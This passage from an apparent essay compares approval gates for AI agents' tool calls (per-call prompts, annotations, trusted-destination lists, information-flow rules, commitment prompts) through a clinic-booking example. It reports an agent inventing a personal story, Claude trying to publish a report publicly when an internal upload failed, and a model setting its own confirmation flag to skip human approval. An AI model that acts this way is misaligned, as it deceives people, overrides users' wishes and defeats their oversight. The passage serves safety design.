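One agent in Project Deal offered a free day with its user's dog. After a long exchange, another employee's agent accepted, and the two employees went through with it. A court would be unlikely to enforce a favour between colleagues, since nobody paid and probably neither side meant to create a legal obligation. But backing out would have disappointed a colleague, who might well have blamed the dog's owner rather than the software.

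The same exchange contained invented details. One agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. This was harmless between colleagues who knew they were dealing with Claude. A stranger could believe such a story, and the user would then have to keep up the pretence or explain that the story was invented.

Steps (c) and (d) could create both kinds of commitment:

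| The user's agent | Legal obligation | What the clinic may expect anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which times are free | None | Nothing much |
| Asks the clinic to hold 10:15 until noon | Probably none | A reply by noon, since the clinic may turn other patients away |
| Accepts 10:15 on the stated terms | Probably a contract | That the patient will come |
| Calls confirm_booking | A contract, with the $60 fee for late cancellation | The same |
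| Mentions that the patient will want weekly sessions | Probably none, because it is too vague | That it should keep a regular slot free |

In the United States and some other countries, a court may enforce a promise even without a contract if the other side reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A supplier that hired staff after an agent promised a large order might sue, but a clinic that turned away one patient before noon probably wouldn't.

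Social expectations are easier to repair than contracts, because a polite message is often enough, but the user has to know about them first. A booking leaves a reference and perhaps a text reminder, whereas a promise to reply by noon exists only in the messages between the two agents. If the host never shows the user those messages, the user won't know that the clinic is waiting for a reply.

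## Which calls should wait for approval

A good approval gate stops only the few calls the user would want to refuse. The physiotherapy booking could take a dozen calls, and perhaps two deserve the user's attention: the search query that names the surgery and the acceptance that exposes the user to the $60 fee. Agent developers disagree about how to catch those two without making the user read all twelve.

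### Three positions

The strictest position is to treat every external call like a message to a person. MCP's specification comes close to this by recommending confirmation prompts for "operations" in general. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that several, including the code editor Zed and Google's Gemini CLI, ask before every ordinary MCP call. The best argument for asking every time is that nobody knows what a call will disclose until the model has written it. A search company may also keep a query for as long as a clinic keeps an email, so a user who wants to read the email before it goes out has much the same reason to read the query.

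Another option is to require approval only for messages to people and rely on a sandbox for calls to machines. In March 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol reported a similar approach among developers of autonomous agents, who see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. A sandbox applies the same limits to every call, while a person reviewing calls eventually stops paying attention. It therefore makes sense to save that person's attention for messages to someone like a receptionist, who might hold a slot or feel misled. But an agent can't search unless the sandbox lets it reach the search company, and the sandbox then won't stop it from mentioning surgery in the query. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability.

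Another approach is to judge a call by its effects, regardless of who receives it. The $60 fee is the same whether a receptionist or a server records the booking. According to the maintainers' post, companies adopting MCP want more tool annotations than the protocol has. Such annotations would help their software apply rules based on a call's effects.

Product documentation mostly takes this approach and treats messages to people as one item on a longer list. Letta, a platform for building agents, lists "communication tools (email, SMS, notifications)" among the tools that typically need approval, and lists API calls with financial implications separately. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, lists payments, deletions and external communications. Such lists can easily leave out calls that disclose information about the user. Letta's list includes some outside services, but because they have rate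 limits, not because of the user information they receive.

Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* lists sending an email and changing data as examples of calls that a person should approve first. Developers can also require the same confirmation for Mistral's built-in web search, so they could hold the knee-surgery query for approval.

### A prompt for every call

This gate shows the complete call and waits for the user to approve or reject it. It needs no labels or lists, and the user can catch any problem they would recognise. It fails when the user approves the call without reading it.

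Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. Since August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, checks calls instead of the user.

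A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness on its own. Let *b* be the share of calls that deserve a refusal, *c* the share of those that the user catches, and *f* the share of harmless calls that the user refuses by mistake. The refusal rate is then:

*r* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose *f* is zero. If 3% of calls are bad and the user catches them all, *r* is 3%. If 20% are bad and the user catches 15% of those, *r* is also 3%. Both users approve 97% of calls, but the second lets through 17 bad calls in every hundred. A 97% approval rate does mean that nearly all the interruptions ended with the user letting the work continue, which is a real drawback.

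Measuring *c* requires planting calls that the user ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue.

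The two checks also overlapped almost completely. People refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and still missed 110.

These figures probably understate how careful people would be at home, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. But the planted commands were meant to look dangerous, while a query like "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" looks ordinary, so a tired user might be even less likely to stop it.

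Anthropic also found that in real work, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Users therefore don't approve everything, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

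A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic reasonably sees this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works well for file edits, which the user can reverse, but a user who interrupts an agent after it has sent a query can't retract the query.

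### How many calls would have to wait

The number of approval prompts depends on which calls require approval. Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls made through its API. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools.

| Measure | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Tool calls (Anthropic) |
| Calls that appear to have a human in the loop in some way | 73% | Tool calls (Anthropic) |
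| Tools that act, for example by editing files or sending email | 36.0% | Published tools (Stein) |
| Tools that read | 50.6% | Published tools (Stein) |
| Tools that act, weighted by popularity | 64.8% | Downloads (Stein) |

If Anthropic's figure is typical, a gate that held only irreversible actions would stop about eight calls in every thousand, few enough for a person to read properly. A gate that held calls to every tool able to act would stop far more. Stein found that such tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, but downloads don't measure how often tools are called. Stein's method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, although someone who installs a browser tool might use it once or ten thousand times.

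Neither count has a category for calls that disclose information. Stein classes internet search as reading, so the knee-surgery query falls in the half of tools that would seem to need the least attention. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Its 0.8% share would surely be much higher if its labels had counted every query that a user can't take back. The figure therefore supports requiring approval based on a call's effects, but it doesn't measure how many approval prompts users would see if disclosure also required approval.

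Software development also accounts for nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample and 67% of Stein's tools. Bookings and payments are a small part of both, but they are growing. Stein found 47 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a collection of 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, so approving each tool before anyone uses it looks unworkable.

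### A prompt triggered by annotations

A host can use the label a server attaches to its tool to decide whether to ask for approval. It might skip the prompt for a tool marked read-only and show one for any other tool. TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for agents, describes such approvals for tools marked as destructive or not read-only.

Missing labels are the most common failure. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on randomly chosen servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of them. Servers labelled either all their tools or none. On most of these servers, a host would therefore prompt for every call if it treated unlabelled tools as dangerous, and for none if it ignored missing labels.

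Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 tools that could do something hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending messages or moving money, with 25 applications that run agents. Under the default settings, 60.7% of these pairs had no enforced human approval. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application prompted for approval unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive.

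The improvement would also add prompts for tools that had looked destructive but turned out to be harmless. Among these tools, the share of tool-application pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Given how people behave after 50 prompts, the added prompts would undo some of the protection. These percentages count pairs, not calls, so they don't measure how many prompts a user would see.

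Correct labels can also let the two most important calls in the booking run without approval. An accurate read-only label lets the search query through. The clinic could fairly label confirm_booking as non-destructive and closed-world. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, was the only host in the study that decided from annotations, and it skips the approval prompt for tools with both of those labels. The agent could then accept the $60 fee without asking.

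It is even harder to write a single label for a general-purpose tool, because a browser can open a timetable in one call and accept a clinic's terms in the next. Stein found that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same 16 months.

### If nobody can answer the prompt

Sometimes an approval request never reaches a person. MCP lets a server request confirmation through the host, a mechanism called elicitation, but some hosts cannot show the request to the user.

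Products differ on whether a tool call that needs approval can run without it. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* explains that operators of its database server can require confirmation for specific tools, but the tool runs anyway if the client can't ask for confirmation. In Spring AI Community's *Approve a Tool in Chat (Human-in-the-Loop)*, no answer within two minutes counts as a refusal.

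A second gap in Couchbase's setting is that it applies to named tools rather than actions. Even if an operator requires confirmation for delete_document_by_id, the agent can delete the same documents through a general query tool without confirmation.

Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default request confirmation before a destructive action. When the host can't relay that request, 130 of them can still run. Of these, 30 proceed without confirmation, and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. Such a flag is a poor substitute for a person's approval. In tests of a server that accepts one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on the first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation.

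Refusing is safer for the user, but it would stop a lot of legitimate work. If every destructive tool that has no other way to reach a person refused whenever it couldn't ask through the host, 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Some of these refusals would block calls the user had already approved in the host, because the server can't see that approval. For confirm_booking, a refusal still seems better than an unexpected fee, since the user can usually book again. A message that cancels an appointment just before the free cancellation period ends is a harder case, because not sending it also costs $60.

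*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications had an approval step that could block a call, while 90.8% kept some kind of log. A log can show the user what the agent sent to the search company, but only after the message has gone out.

### A list of approved destinations

This gate checks each call's destination. It allows calls to addresses on the list and either blocks other calls or prompts the user to approve them. The user makes one decision per company instead of one per call.

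Auto mode in Claude Code uses a list of trusted destinations. By default the list contains only the code repository that the user is working in, and users can add domains, cloud storage and internal services. A classifier weighs the list together with other rules, so the list is less rigid than a network block. The classifier also checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code to it.

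Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it and asked the user. A gate based only on the type of action would have treated both uploads the same way.

A list of trusted destinations typically fails because it doesn't limit what the agent can send to them. If the search company is on the list, the agent can search for "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" as freely as "physiotherapy clinics 3056". Once the user has approved the clinic, the agent can send it the whole discharge letter and then accept the fee. A list works best for services with a narrow job and fixed fields, such as the timetable, but calls to those services also least need approval.

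### A rule that follows private data

A gate can instead track where the contents of a call came from. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. In a simple version, every piece of data carries the set of recipients who may have it, and anything made from two pieces may go only to recipients allowed to have both:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

| Data | Who may have it |
|---|---|
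| The operation, from the discharge letter | The clinic |
| The postcode | The clinic and the search company |
| A query built from both | The clinic |
| A query built from the postcode and "physiotherapy clinics" | The clinic and the search company |

The gate stops the original query because the search company isn't in its set, and passes the shorter one.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) summarises two designs that apply this idea to agents. Microsoft's FIDES gives the agent's planner labels for the confidentiality of data (how secret it is) and its integrity (how far to trust it). CaMeL protects the agent's sequence of actions from planted instructions and uses permissions called capabilities to restrict where data can go.

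Language models make the tracking difficult. Software can follow a value that a conventional program copies from one place to another, but a model reads the letter, the calendar and the request together and then writes a new sentence that might depend on any of them. A cautious tracker has to treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as private. MCP's maintainers give an example of such a policy, which blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. This policy would also block a harmless search for clinics. A more permissive tracker has to judge which facts a sentence contains, usually by using another model, which can miss a paraphrase.

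Enforcement seems to matter more than the wording of the rule. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) reports that a rule based on contextual integrity had almost no effect as an instruction to the agent but a decisive one when a separate mechanism enforced it. The mechanism could judge only the flows it had extracted, which covered 70.5% of what the agent read, so a fact in the other 29.5% could be sent unchecked. The paper speculates, without testing this, that most of the benefit comes from writing the flows out explicitly rather than from the power to block them.

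The same kind of check can cover step (c). *PiSAs* (2026) applied PrivacyChecker to messages between agents before they were sent. The tool describes each information flow in a message by the five parameters of contextual integrity, and removes or generalises those that don't fit the context. If the clinic's agent asks which knee it is, the tool could keep the answer but remove a mention of the user's medication.

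### PrivacyFlow and what the recipient can work out

PrivacyFlow goes further by asking what each recipient could infer. It splits the agent into a planner, which decides what to share, and an executor, which carries out the plan. The planner works through five stages:

1. It rates how sensitive the requested data is and looks for data that would move from one setting to another.
2. It drafts a plan, recording where each item came from, why someone collected it, who would receive it and what that recipient already knows.
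3. It simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with the old.
4. It checks every flow, including inferences and calls to tools along the way, against the norms of the original setting.
5. It decides to go ahead, block the plan or consult the user. It can also send the plan back for changes.

When a plan shares too much, the planner tries to leave details out, then to make them less precise, then to mask them. It asks the user only if none of these works.

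The third stage can find leaks that checking against a list of private facts would miss. In a pilot study, an agent sent a meeting agenda that mentioned procedure deviations and remediation actions. The agenda didn't mention an audit, but the manager who received it was under review and could infer that one was happening. In the booking example, the search company may already have received a query about ligament reconstruction. A check that included earlier queries could flag "physiotherapy clinics 3056", which looks harmless on its own.

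Staab and colleagues tested the system on 986 sequences of office and personal tasks, with about six tasks in each. Three of the six models show the main pattern:

| Model | Sequences with no detected leak, before and after | Average task success (0 to 1), before and after | Steps on which it consulted the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9%, 75.1% | 0.970, 0.942 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8%, 68.8% | 0.964, 0.909 | 25.3% |
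| GPT-5.4 | 38.3%, 75.3% | 0.922, 0.766 | 89.4% |

Simply telling the agent to protect privacy had little effect. In the three models tested this way, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell.

PrivacyFlow improved privacy for every model, but GPT-5.4 achieved this partly by asking the user about nearly everything. If user-approved consultations count as successes, the share of sequences in which GPT-5.4 both protected privacy and did at least half the work rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. The user in these tests was another language model, which accepted most proposals, so the 98.2% may reflect its readiness to agree more than good privacy decisions. A prompt for every call is unreliable when users approve most requests this way.

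With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system took about 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Its most common remaining mistake, in 101 of 200 failures examined, was sending more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address to someone who only had to confirm a ZIP code. The software also doesn't force the executor to keep to the approved items.

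There is also less evidence about calls to machines. The agents could use mail, calendars, notes and social media, and most outgoing calls in the steps that leaked information were emails. The tests included no equivalent of the search company, although the method should apply to one. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and judged the leaks, which could favour some agents over others.

### A prompt for publishing, paying and agreeing

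The last gate lets most calls through and prompts the user only when a call would make something public, spend money or accept terms. These prompts should be rare enough that the user will read them, and each can show the information needed to decide. For the booking, that means the time, the $140 price and the cancellation terms rather than a block of JSON.

Tool names don't reliably indicate these effects. A plain "yes" in step (c) may already have made the contract, so the gate has to check the content of messages as well as calls to tools that book or pay. It also has to check who can read anything the agent posts.

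A gate can recognise a call's effect and still misjudge whether the user has already agreed to it. In tests described by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "Book me a physio session" permits a booking, but perhaps not one that already costs $60 to cancel.

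Anthropic's design reduces this problem in two ways. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. The classifier also checks work when one agent hands it to a helper, because inside the helper the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, and a later check might wrongly conclude that the user had asked for the action. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. Few users would mind that rate, but the calls were mostly coding and included little bargaining with other people's agents.

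Standing permissions can bypass the approval step entirely, as the Muse user found after choosing "Always". A permission limited to one clinic and one price would be safer than a permission covering all bookings.

This gate lets ordinary disclosures through. The knee-surgery query publishes nothing, costs nothing and accepts no terms, so the user never sees it.

### The booking under each gate

The last two gates cover each other's gaps fairly well. The data rule can trim the search query without asking the user, and the prompt for commitments can stop the agent before it accepts the fee. Together they might show the user only one prompt for the whole booking, if the data rule detects the mention of surgery and the other gate detects an acceptance written in ordinary language. A prompt for every call would also hold both the query and the acceptance for approval, but it would help only if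 the user was still reading the prompts.

The table assumes that:

- the timetable and search tools carry honest read-only labels, and the annotation gate skips only tools with that label;
- the user has approved the transit authority and the search company, but not yet the clinic;
- the data rule lets the clinic have the operation and suitable times, and nothing else from the user's files;
- the last gate reads messages as well as tool names.

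"Held" means that the gate stops the call until someone decides. The other entries show what gets through.

| Call | Every call | Annotations | Approved destinations | Private data | Publishes, pays or agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Timetable lookup | Held | Passes: a stop and a time | Passes: a stop and a time | Passes: a stop and a time | Passes: a stop and a time |
| (b) Search query | Held | Passes: the surgery and the postcode | Passes: the surgery and the postcode | Held, or trimmed to leave out the surgery | Passes: the surgery and the postcode |
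| (c) Discussion with the booking agent | Held at every message | Not checked, because the labels belong to MCP tools: the operation and the acceptance pass | Held once, for the new clinic; then the operation and the acceptance pass | Passes: the operation and the acceptance; the full letter is held | Passes: the operation; the acceptance is held |
| (d) confirm_booking | Held | Held | Passes if the user approved the clinic in (c): the $60 fee | Passes: the $60 fee | Held |
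| (e) Email to the receptionist | Held | Held | Held once, for the new clinic | Passes: the operation and any acceptance; other private details are held | Held if it accepts a time; otherwise the operation passes |
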